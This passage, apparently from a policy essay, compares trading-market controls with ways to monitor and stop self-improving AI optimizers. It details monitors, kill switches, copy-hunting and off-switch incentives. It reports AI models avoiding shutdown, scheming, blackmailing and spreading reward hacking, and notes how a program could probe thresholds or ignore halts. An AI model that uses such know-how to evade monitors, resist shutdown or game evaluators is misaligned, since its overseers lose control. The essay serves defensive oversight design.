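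False alarms make it difficult to choose between having a person review each alarm and stopping the run automatically. Suppose an optimizer runs a million commands, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor flags 99 per cent of harmful commands and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The monitor will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 84 hours, and would probably start to rush after the first few dozen false alarms. If every alarm stopped the run automatically, the run would stop about a thousand times.

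Pausing a program in a sandbox does little harm, so a developer can tolerate more false stops than a trading firm can, and can set the monitor to react to weaker evidence. RTS 6 requires firms to review their surveillance for market manipulation at least once a year, including how well it limits false alarms and missed cases. An optimizer's monitor would need that review much more often, because a harmless new behavior in one version can trigger many false alarms.

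### Outside records and traceable actions

A monitor that relies on the firm's own logs can miss errors in those logs. Article 17 therefore requires the firm to reconcile its logs with the records of trading venues, brokers, data providers and clearing members (the firms that guarantee and settle trades). Where these outsiders supply their records in real time, the firm must reconcile in real time too. Suppose the firm's log shows purchases of 36,000 shares and the venue's record shows 51,000. Even before it finds the cause, the firm knows that it has lost track of 15,000 shares and that any limit calculated from its log is based on the wrong total.

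An AI developer could compare the sandbox's log with the cloud provider's bill, the network's traffic records and the login records of each service the program uses. If the log accounts for 40 hours of processor time and the provider charges for 55, something is running that the log doesn't cover, possibly a copy of the program. The comparison depends on outsiders keeping good records and sharing them, as trading venues do. The owner of an internet server may do neither, and at least two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

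Under Article 12, the European Commission also requires the firm to be able to identify the algorithm responsible for every order it has sent, along with the trader, trading desk or client. With that information, the firm can stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running. Supervisors need it too because, as ESMA points out, it can be difficult to tell which strategy caused disorderly or abusive trading when a firm runs several algorithms at once.

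The equivalent for an optimizer would be to give each version its own credentials and have the gateway label every action with the version, the run and the employee who started the run. If all versions shared one password, no one could tell from the outside services' records which version had acted. Copies and helper programs that a version starts would need labels that can be traced to that version.

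Even a complete set of labels may point to the wrong version. Suppose version 12 writes a tool for clearing disk space, and version 40 runs it and deletes a customer's files. The gateway's label identifies version 40, but the faulty code came from version 12, and every version descended from version 12 may have the same tool. The log needs to show which version wrote the code as well as which version ran it. The archive's record of each version's ancestors supplies most of that information, and trading firms get similar information from their change records.

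### What a kill function leaves untouched

Under Article 12, a firm's kill function must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue the firm is connected to. Suppose the fund manager who is buying 60,000 shares in 200 orders of 300 has completed 120 orders and has 5 waiting when somebody uses the kill function. The 5 waiting orders are cancelled, unless sellers' orders match them before the cancellation arrives. The fund still owns 36,000 shares, worth $720,000 at $20 each, and a 5 per cent fall in the price would cost it $36,000. The algorithm also still has 75 orders to send, and it will carry on sending them unless the firm shuts it down as well.

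Article 14 requires the firm to have a plan that covers when to use the kill function, how to shut down an algorithm, and how to manage its outstanding orders and positions by other means. The firm must train its staff on the plan, test the plan every year, and be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading conditions.

That last requirement matters because a sudden stop can itself do harm. Some firms continuously offer to buy and sell a share, and other traders rely on those offers. If a large one stops trading during a sharp fall, the next seller may find no buyer near the last price. A stop can also leave a transaction half finished. Suppose an algorithm is meant to buy $10 million of shares and then sell $10 million of futures to cancel out the risk. If it is stopped between the two trades, the firm is exposed to the full $10 million. If the firm then sells the shares all at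 once, it may push the price down. Knight still held its unwanted positions when its orders finally stopped, and it had to get rid of them in a market that its own trading had moved.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Trading algorithms and sandboxed optimizers mostly fall outside that rule at present, but the concept of a safe state is useful for both. A trading firm can define it fairly precisely as no waiting orders, no running algorithm and a known position that somebody is managing, while an optimizer's developer would need a longer definition.

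### Stopping a self-improving optimizer

If the optimizer has never left its sandbox, suspending the sandbox is almost all the developer has to do. Stopping the program takes more work if it has had accounts, network access or permission to install software. The developer should probably close the gateway first, because that blocks every action that passes through it, whichever copy of the program sends it. The order of the remaining steps depends on the incident, except that the developer should save the program's memory before ending any process, because it may hold the only record of what the program was doing.

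| Step | Can the developer reverse it? | What it does not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the running processes | Yes, from a saved state | Work that was half finished, such as a database with some records moved and others not |
| Withdraw passwords and access keys | Yes, by issuing new ones | Anything the program read, changed or passed on while it had access |
| Freeze the archive | Yes | Harm from versions already installed elsewhere |
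| Find and stop copies | Yes, if the developer saves each one first | Whatever the copies did, and any copy on a machine the developer doesn't control |
| Withdraw released code | Yes, by publishing it again | Copies that other people have downloaded or built into their own software |
| Ask others to delete released data | There is little to reverse | The release itself, because nobody can make a reader forget or prove that no copy remains |

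Software can pause a process, revoke a key or close an archive by itself at the first serious alert, because the developer can reverse any of these steps within minutes of finding that the alarm was false. Deletion is permanent and destroys evidence, so software should not delete the program's files until a person decides to, even if deleting them seems safest at the time.

An emergency stop also can't undo some of the program's own actions, such as publishing data or sending an email. A company that has installed faulty code from the program will have the fault until it installs a correction. A trading firm can usually close an unwanted position at the market price, but a developer has no similar way to reverse the leak of a customer list. Actions that can't be undone this way need a person's approval at the gateway beforehand.

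Finding copies has no counterpart in trading. The developer can look for them by checking the labels on past actions, the cloud provider's bill and attempts to use withdrawn keys. A failed login from an unfamiliar machine after the keys have changed is a good sign that a copy is still running there. The search should include scheduled tasks, because a program may have set one up for an ordinary purpose, such as restarting itself after a crash, and that task would undo the stop. A search can't prove that no copy remains, so restricting copying before an incident is more useful than searching afterwards.

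ESMA expects a firm that outsources an algorithm to be able to suspend or terminate its trading without the supplier's consent or help. A developer who rents computing from one company and a language model from another should be able to cut off the program's use of either in the same way. The rule is even more useful when applied to the program itself, so that stopping it doesn't depend on its own code. A halt command that the program must carry out works only if the current version still contains the code to obey it. The host machine can suspend the program, or the gateway can cut it off, whatever code it contains. A halt command is still useful for a tidy shutdown, as long as the developer follows it with a suspension or cutoff after a few seconds.

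### Reading numbers and reading code

All of this assumes somebody has noticed a problem. Order flow is fairly easy to watch because an order consists largely of numbers. A monitor can compare the order's price with the market's, its size with a maximum, and the number of orders in the last second with a normal range. These checks don't require knowing why the algorithm sent the order.

A code change has no such numbers. Suppose a program may delete a file only if the file both belongs to its project and has a backup. A one-word edit, from "and" to "or", would let the program delete project files that have no backup. A monitor can detect the danger only by analyzing what the line does, and perhaps how a dozen other files use the result.

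One response is to monitor a program's outputs instead of trying to understand its code or model. The Financial Markets Standards Board, a private body led by market participants, argues in *AI in Trading* (2026) that attempts to explain how AI models reach their decisions will run into practical limits as the models become more complex. It favors monitoring outputs and applying independent controls in proportion to the risk. A firm may be unable to work out why a model forecast a certain price, but it can compare the forecast with the actual price an hour later. Price collars and position limits outside the model cap the losses from a bad forecast.

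The argument is a good one for the systems FMSB describes, in which AI mostly supplies forecasts and other inputs to conventional trading software and people supervise the result. But FMSB drew its observations from discussions with its members, who would bear the cost of any duty to explain their models, and it gives no figures on how many errors output monitoring catches.

ESMA and FMSB disagree less than they appear to. ESMA thinks trading algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. But it bases this on a rule that compliance staff should have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and a firm can meet that standard without tracing each output to its causes. FMSB still wants firms to validate models before relying on them.

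For an optimizer, FMSB's exceptions matter more than its disagreement with ESMA. FMSB accepts that its conclusion would change if an AI system operated with full autonomy, or if firms put AI inside the control layer. A self-improving optimizer that runs overnight without supervision is close to full autonomy. A developer who has a language model review the changes, because there is more code than people can read, has put AI inside the control layer.

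Monitoring outputs may also not be enough even with people in charge. A bad price forecast becomes apparent within the hour and usually costs little, but the first visible output of a bad code edit may be the deletion of the only backup. Code can also sit unused for years before something activates it, as Knight's Power Peg did, and until then it produces no output to monitor.

Monitoring is also difficult because someone has to specify what bad output looks like. FMSB describes a hypothetical trading agent that adjusts its own quotes and learns to get better prices by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them. Nobody designed it to manipulate the market, but the effect is the same as if they had. FMSB proposes an independent control that detects prohibited patterns. This is reasonable because regulators have already described this pattern in detail, but a program that rewrites itself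 may find a harmful pattern that nobody has described.

In another FMSB example, an AI system scans notes about a firm's clients and adjusts the prices it offers them. Each price may be within its limits even though similar clients in different regions get different treatment. FMSB concedes that if nobody can tell why the system changed a price, bias is harder to spot and the firm will struggle to show that it was fair. An optimizer's edits could raise the same problem. Each might look acceptable on its own, and reviewers could tell that they all weaken the same safeguard only if they knew why the optimizer made them.

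### Looking inside the model

When a language model writes the edits, monitors can also use the reasoning the model writes before it acts and the activity inside the model while it works. Written reasoning is easier to use because it is already in words, but it seems to be becoming less useful. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

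Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gives this as one reason the team changed its focus. It used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms. It now concentrates on tools that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read internal activity directly. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported a similar change in the work of Google DeepMind's team. Both decisions lend some support to FMSB's doubts about complete explanations. But the teams are looking for partial explanations good enough to act on, rather than relying on outputs alone.

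One such tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first copy receives a long list of numbers recorded inside the original model and writes a description of it. The second copy reconstructs the numbers as closely as it can from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the numbers.

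Anthropic used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, even though it had not written this, and the researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods. In a separate test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it.

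Monitoring for one particular signal takes fewer resources. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. These probes look for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and says its probes can detect it in real time and on a large scale. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. But such a detector is close to what an optimizer's developer needs, because gaming the evaluator is the fault the loop is most likely to reward.

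Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on its models in use. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for caution is that the translation tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

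Self-improvement makes it harder to monitor a model's internal activity. Researchers fit a probe to a particular model, so it should keep working while an optimizer rewrites only the software around that model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Once the optimizer retrains the model, somebody has to check the probe again. If the loop also discards every version that sets off the probe, it may keep versions that game the evaluator undetected. Internal activity can show what the model was doing when it wrote an edit, but not what the edit will do when another version runs it. A model can also write a dangerous line by mistake, with no bad intention to detect.

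### The incentive to avoid a stop

A fixed trading algorithm may be hard to stop, but only by accident. Power Peg kept sending orders because a counter was broken, and its code had no representation of a shutdown and no way to prevent one. A system that plans ahead, however, can work out that it won't finish its task if somebody switches it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a system would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human, but is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative. The robot can bypass the human and act, which is worth *U*; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

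They first assume that the human is rational, which here means that the human knows *U* and allows the action only when it is not harmful. If the robot waits, the result is *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative, in other words the larger of *U* and 0. The average of that, over everything the robot considers possible, is E[max(*U*, 0)]. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can do is to act when the average of *U* is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). Deferring to the human is therefore worth

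E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is never negative, because the human removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. But it is zero if the robot is certain of the sign of *U*, even if it is uncertain of the size. If *U* is certainly positive, both terms equal E[*U*], and if it is certainly negative, both are 0.

Suppose an optimizer has a new version ready to install and estimates an 80 per cent chance that the version will gain the developer 10 and a 20 per cent chance that it will lose the developer 30. Installing it at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the developer reviews it first and decides correctly, the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the developer rejects a bad version. Deferring to the developer therefore adds 6. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. Its last column no longer assumes that the developer always decides correctly,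 and shows how often the developer could approve a bad version or reject a good one before deferring stopped being worthwhile.

| What the optimizer believes | Install at once | Defer | Value of deferring | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of +10, 20% chance of −30 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −30 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Equal chances of +5 and +15 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
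| Certainly +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The last column should concern developers. An optimizer that is 99 per cent confident would gain by bypassing a reviewer who is wrong 1 time in 20, and people who review unfamiliar code may well be wrong that often. Any delay from waiting for review would further lower the error rate it would tolerate. In the last two rows, even a tiny loss from waiting would make acting alone the better option for the optimizer.

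Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the value of deferring becomes

*σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *s* is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises as *U* rises, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the information in the human's choice, and the second is what it would expect to lose if the switch were triggered at random. The paper's example of a poor overseer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, because the toddler's use of an off switch would give almost no information about the car's driving.

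The formula suggests making the system less certain, but an optimizer that has no idea whether its versions are any good will refer everything to its developer and be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that adding more uncertainty reduces its value further when it has more actions to choose among. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworks the model so that *U* is set by chance and only the human can see it. It describes the same trade-off between a robot that resists correction and one that is too inefficient to help.

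The result also depends on the human seeing what matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each side sees only part of the situation, and the AI system can have an incentive to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose a monitor shows a reviewer that a program is deleting thousands of files, but only the program has the record showing that the files are temporary. A sensible reviewer would stop the program, which could predict this and serve the reviewer better by carrying on. A program that was wrong about the files would reach the same conclusion. Better monitoring therefore helps people decide when to stop a program and, if the program's goal is to help them, also reduces its incentive to avoid being stopped.

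The game assumes a robot that tries to serve the human and treats a press of the switch as evidence that it has made a mistake. Most optimizers do not have that goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects versions by their benchmark score, so a halt gives no information and only lowers the score. In tests, some language models have also acted to avoid being shut down. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* lists scheming and blackmail by Anthropic's Claude among its examples.

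A self-improving program can become harder to stop even if no model in it plans to resist. Suppose false alarms halt 5 per cent of test runs, each halted run counts as a failure, and the current version solves half its tasks when nothing interrupts it. A new version that ignores the halt command but is otherwise identical would score 2.5 points higher, and the loop might keep it for that reason alone. The developer can remove this advantage by rerunning every halted task from the start. Leaving halted tasks out of the score would let a version raise its score by setting off the alarm whenever a task looked difficult. With reruns, a halt has almost no effect on the score, much as earlier proposals aimed to make AI systems indifferent to being switched off. The developer should also fail any version that keeps working after a halt command, however well it did on the task.

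## Who holds the controls

Anyone who controls the machine a program runs on can stop a version that ignores halt commands, if they want to. But a developer whose optimizer keeps setting records has reasons to let it run, much as a trader on a good day has reasons to raise a limit. Trading rules therefore give several controls to the broker, the firm's own risk staff and the exchange rather than the trader.

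### The broker's exclusive control

Before the Market Access Rule, some brokers took a customer's word that it checked its own orders. The SEC ended this by putting the checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's staff must be able to watch the controls in real time, and only they may decide to change a setting, such as a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker can buy the software from a vendor and run it on the vendor's premises, but the vendor must be independent of the customer. A formally separate vendor can still fail this test if its other business with the customer could interfere with its work. The broker must also investigate whether the software works rather than rely on the vendor's assurance.

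One firm objected that customers' own technology could be just as effective, and another that the delay from a separate system could destroy the business model of some options traders. The SEC accepted that some customers had good systems and let them keep stricter limits of their own. But it would not let a broker rely on those systems, because the customers would then in effect be policing themselves. It allowed one exception, for certain regulatory checks that require knowing the ultimate customer. A broker may assign these by written contract to another registered broker that knows the customer better, but the first broker remains responsible for the result.

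The SEC's argument is largely that the broker bears the immediate financial risk of every order sent under its name. This gives the broker a reason to keep the limits tight, even though it also earns more when customers trade more.

The rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply and that the firm has reviewed them. Several firms wanted a risk or compliance officer, or an outside firm, to sign instead, but the SEC kept the chief executive. Signing a certification doesn't reveal faults in the controls, and the certification can omit what the rule requires. The SEC found that Knight Capital's certification described the firm's processes without certifying that its controls complied.

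Giving the broker exclusive control keeps customers from changing their own limits, but it doesn't keep a broker from changing the limits on its own systems. Knight was a broker, so the rule put it in charge of the checks on its own order router. An AI laboratory that runs an optimizer on its own machines is in the same position.

### Independent staff inside the firm

European rules deal with this gap by dividing responsibilities within the firm. The opening chapters of RTS 6, in the UK text *General Organisational Requirements*, require a firm to separate its trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorized trading. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk function that doesn't report to that trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. An outside company may serve as the risk function. Compliance staff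 must always have access to the kill function or be able to reach the people who do.

The risk function also writes the annual validation report, which is checked by the firm's internal auditors, if there are any. According to ESMA, traders, risk managers and compliance staff should set the pre-trade limits together, with help from the technology staff. Traders know what a normal order looks like, and the others are there to stop them from setting limits for their own convenience.

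An AI developer could copy most of this before any law requires it. The researcher who starts a run would watch it, and so would somebody whose pay and promotion don't depend on its results. The second person would control the gateway and could pause the loop without asking permission. The risk staff would need to understand the optimizer well enough to question it. RTS 6 requires equivalent knowledge from risk and compliance staff at trading firms.

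Formal independence is weak protection by itself. Citigroup had separate monitoring teams in 2022, and they still missed or filtered out hundreds of alerts. Monitors inside an AI company can also be overruled by a chief executive who wants the run to continue, which is the main reason to give an outsider some power.

### What an exchange can do

A trading venue is in a stronger position than a firm's risk department because every order must pass through the venue's systems to execute there. The FCA, the UK regulator, reproduces the EU rules for venues, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, in its handbook. Article 18 of those rules requires venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second, run their own pre-trade controls and have mechanisms for managing volatility. A venue must also be able to demand information about a member's controls and to suspend the member's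 access, either on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the firm that guarantees the member's trades or a regulator.

Venues must have their own kill function. They can cancel a member's waiting orders if the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension ordered by the market operator or a regulator. Cancellation on request would help a firm whose faulty program had locked it out of its own systems. Venues can also cancel completed trades if the venue's systems malfunction, which a member's kill function cannot do.

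The same rules cover sponsored access, where a client's orders reach the venue without passing through the member's own systems. Article 22, in the text from the FCA (2019), requires the venue to authorize this access and allows only the member providing it to set the client's limits. ESMA adds that the member's controls must be separate from any the client runs, and that a firm shouldn't rely solely on the venue's controls. A client's order may therefore face three sets of checks, run separately by the client, the member and the venue.

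Venues must publish their policies on halts, suspensions and cancellations, but they may keep the exact order limits and volatility settings confidential. An AI developer could do the same. An optimizer's operators need to know that a limit exists and what happens after a breach, but if the optimizer has access to the exact threshold, its search can settle just below it. Secrecy only delays this, because a program can find a threshold by testing it, so the gateway should also report repeated near misses.

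### Halting the whole market

Limits on each firm can't stop a fall in prices caused by many firms reacting to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor started an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a report published that September by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers had appeared who would hold the contracts.

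At 2:45 pm an automatic control at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and the price soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes because no similar pause covered them, and some traded for as little as a cent. The market-wide halt did not take effect because the Dow Jones index fell by less than 10 per cent, the lowest threshold.

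US regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and lowered the market-wide thresholds. Since 2013, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close has halted trading for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall halts it again, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day.

Trading halts may speed up the selling they are meant to calm, which researchers call the magnet effect. Suppose a share closed at $100 and has since fallen to $94. Trading will halt if the price reaches $93, and a fund has to sell soon. The fund sees an even chance that the price will rise to $96 or fall to $93. If it falls, the fund won't be able to sell until trading resumes at about $90. Waiting is therefore worth $93 on average, so the fund sells now at $94, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Without the halt, the fund could sell at $93 on the way down, so waiting would be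 worth $94.50 on average and the fund would wait.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, presents a model in which a halt makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it. China's experience in January 2016 fits the model. Its new system halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January, the market reached the second threshold within minutes of reopening from the first halt, and the authorities suspended the system that night, after four trading days. However, the thresholds were unusually close together, and the market was already falling for other reasons.

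Evidence from the United States is more mixed. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath studied pauses in individual shares on Nasdaq. Traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards. The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that it had calmed trading without causing harm. But some of the group's members run the halts, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

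The case for halts is strongest when programs are reacting to one another's activity, as in 2010, because even a five-second pause can interrupt the cycle. It is weaker when investors have a lasting reason to sell and can see the halt coming, because they may rush to sell before it starts. Optimizers could show a similar "magnet effect". If a developer pauses every run after a known number of new versions, a search that keeps whatever scores highest before the pause may favour hurried changes. A market-wide halt for AI would be hard to operate at present because there is no shared measure, comparable to the stock index that exchanges watch, to show that optimizers at different companies are going wrong together.

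### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also influence one another through shared work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions prohibited.

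Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. The difference was due to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

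Catching a cheat did not stop later agents from cheating. Even a rejected cheat shows the next agent how to pass a test that correct code fails. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected.

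Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One agent in each network was set to cheat every round. The share of cheaters among the rest rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12 per cent. In small teams, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the record contained an accepted cheat.

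The cheating didn't always persist. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, and in the large networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The figures don't show how often such cheating would start in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

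An optimizer's archive resembles Vaid's shared record, since new versions build on whatever the evaluator accepted. The weak transfer through notes is mildly reassuring, but a child version inherits its parent's code, which may contain the cheat. Whoever runs the gate should therefore hide rejected cheats from other agents, repair the faulty test and give agents a way to report it. Testing each version alone, as most release tests do, could also miss behaviour that appears only when a version sees other agents' successful cheats.

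### Who could act as the broker

A broker is an effective gatekeeper because every order passes through it, only it can change the limits, and it loses money if they are too loose. The obvious candidates for the same role in AI each lack at least one of these features.

| Candidate | What it could stop | Why it falls short of a broker |
|---|---|---|
| **Cloud provider**, which rents out computing | Every process on its machines, and their network traffic | It can measure activity but not easily judge code, and it doesn't bear the cost of harm to others |
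| **Model provider**, which sells access to a language model | Every request to the model | Code that the model has already written runs without it |
| **Code repository**, which stores and distributes software | The release of new versions to other users | It sees nothing until somebody uploads the code |
| **Auditor** | Nothing directly, unless a contract or law gives it that power | It visits from time to time, and the developer usually chooses and pays it |

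For a small company that rents all its computing, the cloud provider is probably the best choice to hold the controls. It can suspend a program regardless of what code the program contains, and its billing records already provide an outside check. It could also cap the number of copies and require a named person to restart the run after each pause. But it would have little reason to do this, because it earns money from every hour of computing and doesn't pay for the customer's mistakes. The SEC could rely on the broker's self-interest because the broker was already liable. A cloud provider would need similar liability, by law or contract, to have the same incentive.

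The model provider can better judge the purpose of a program's edits, because it handles the requests that lead to them. It could also combine warning signs from many customers, which no single customer can do. But this would mean reading customers' proprietary code, and a developer could avoid the monitoring by switching to a downloadable model that needs no provider.

The largest laboratories pose a harder problem because they often fill several of these roles themselves. Google develops models, rents out computing power and stores its own code. If such a company runs an optimizer on its own machines, with its own model and a private repository, the program does not have to pass any control held by an outsider.

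A trading order cannot move the market until it leaves the firm, so a check at that point is early enough to prevent harm. For a self-improving AI program, a check at release may come too late, because a version that never leaves the laboratory can still write the next version, train another model or change the tests that later versions have to pass. By the time a company offers a product to the public, the important decisions may have been made hundreds of versions earlier. An outside check at release would catch some faults, but the laboratory would also need independent control over which versions are installed internally.

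### Duties on frontier developers

Most of the laws and commitments covering companies that build the most advanced models apply when a company releases a model. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, goes furthest in regulating how companies use models internally. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

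Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law also requires a public report for each new model, but only on release, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

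Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for internal use. Developers submit these summaries confidentially, and the law exempts them from the state's Public Records Act. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, an optimizer would produce about 520 versions between two quarterly summaries. The summaries could help the state notice a trend, but they are too infrequent for it to check each version before use.

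The law's threshold for catastrophe is also high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Knight's loss was less than half the damage threshold. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate provision is closer to the problem of self-improvement and applies even if no one has been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

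The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. Signatories assess risks during development as well as at release, bring in outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents. The code lists the ability to self-improve among the capabilities signatories should consider. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market and exempts research and development before release, so a model that a laboratory never releases may fall outside the code's reach.

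US federal measures are voluntary. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government can examine advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, if the developers agree (Newsday, 2026). These examinations do not cover internal use. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms more bluntly, ending with "police yourselves". In 2010, the SEC refused to let brokers' customers do this, in almost the same words.

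The Accord initially had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors' work itself has no deadline.

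| Measure | Binding? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | **Yes**, through the published framework and confidential summaries |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is; the code is voluntary | **Partly**, mainly during the development of models meant for the EU market |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | **No**, only the period before public release |
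| White House Accord | No | **Unclear**, because the published commitments don't specify |

The Accord's technical controls might be its most relevant part for an optimizer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the aim that models should not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A laboratory could apply that aim to internal runs, and the sandbox failures of 2026 give it good reason to. An auditor could then check whether the program can reach its own gateway, who can change the limits and whether the halt works. But an auditor hired by the company, with no fixed deadline and no power to stop a run, is closer to RTS 6's internal validation than to a broker.

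### Whether regulators should see the code

An outside overseer may need to read the program as well as the company's description of it. In 2015 the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, proposed a rule called Regulation AT. It would have required many automated traders to keep their source code in a repository and make it available to the CFTC and the Department of Justice without a subpoena.

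Supporters, including the CFTC's chairman Timothy Massad, argued that investigators might need the code after a market disruption to work out what had happened, so a firm should preserve it like any other important record. Opponents considered the code a firm's most valuable secret. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner, argued that a subpoena gives the owner a chance to challenge the demand in court, and that the government could not promise to protect the code from hackers. Traders also pointed out that source code reveals little about an algorithm's behaviour without the data and settings it used on the day.

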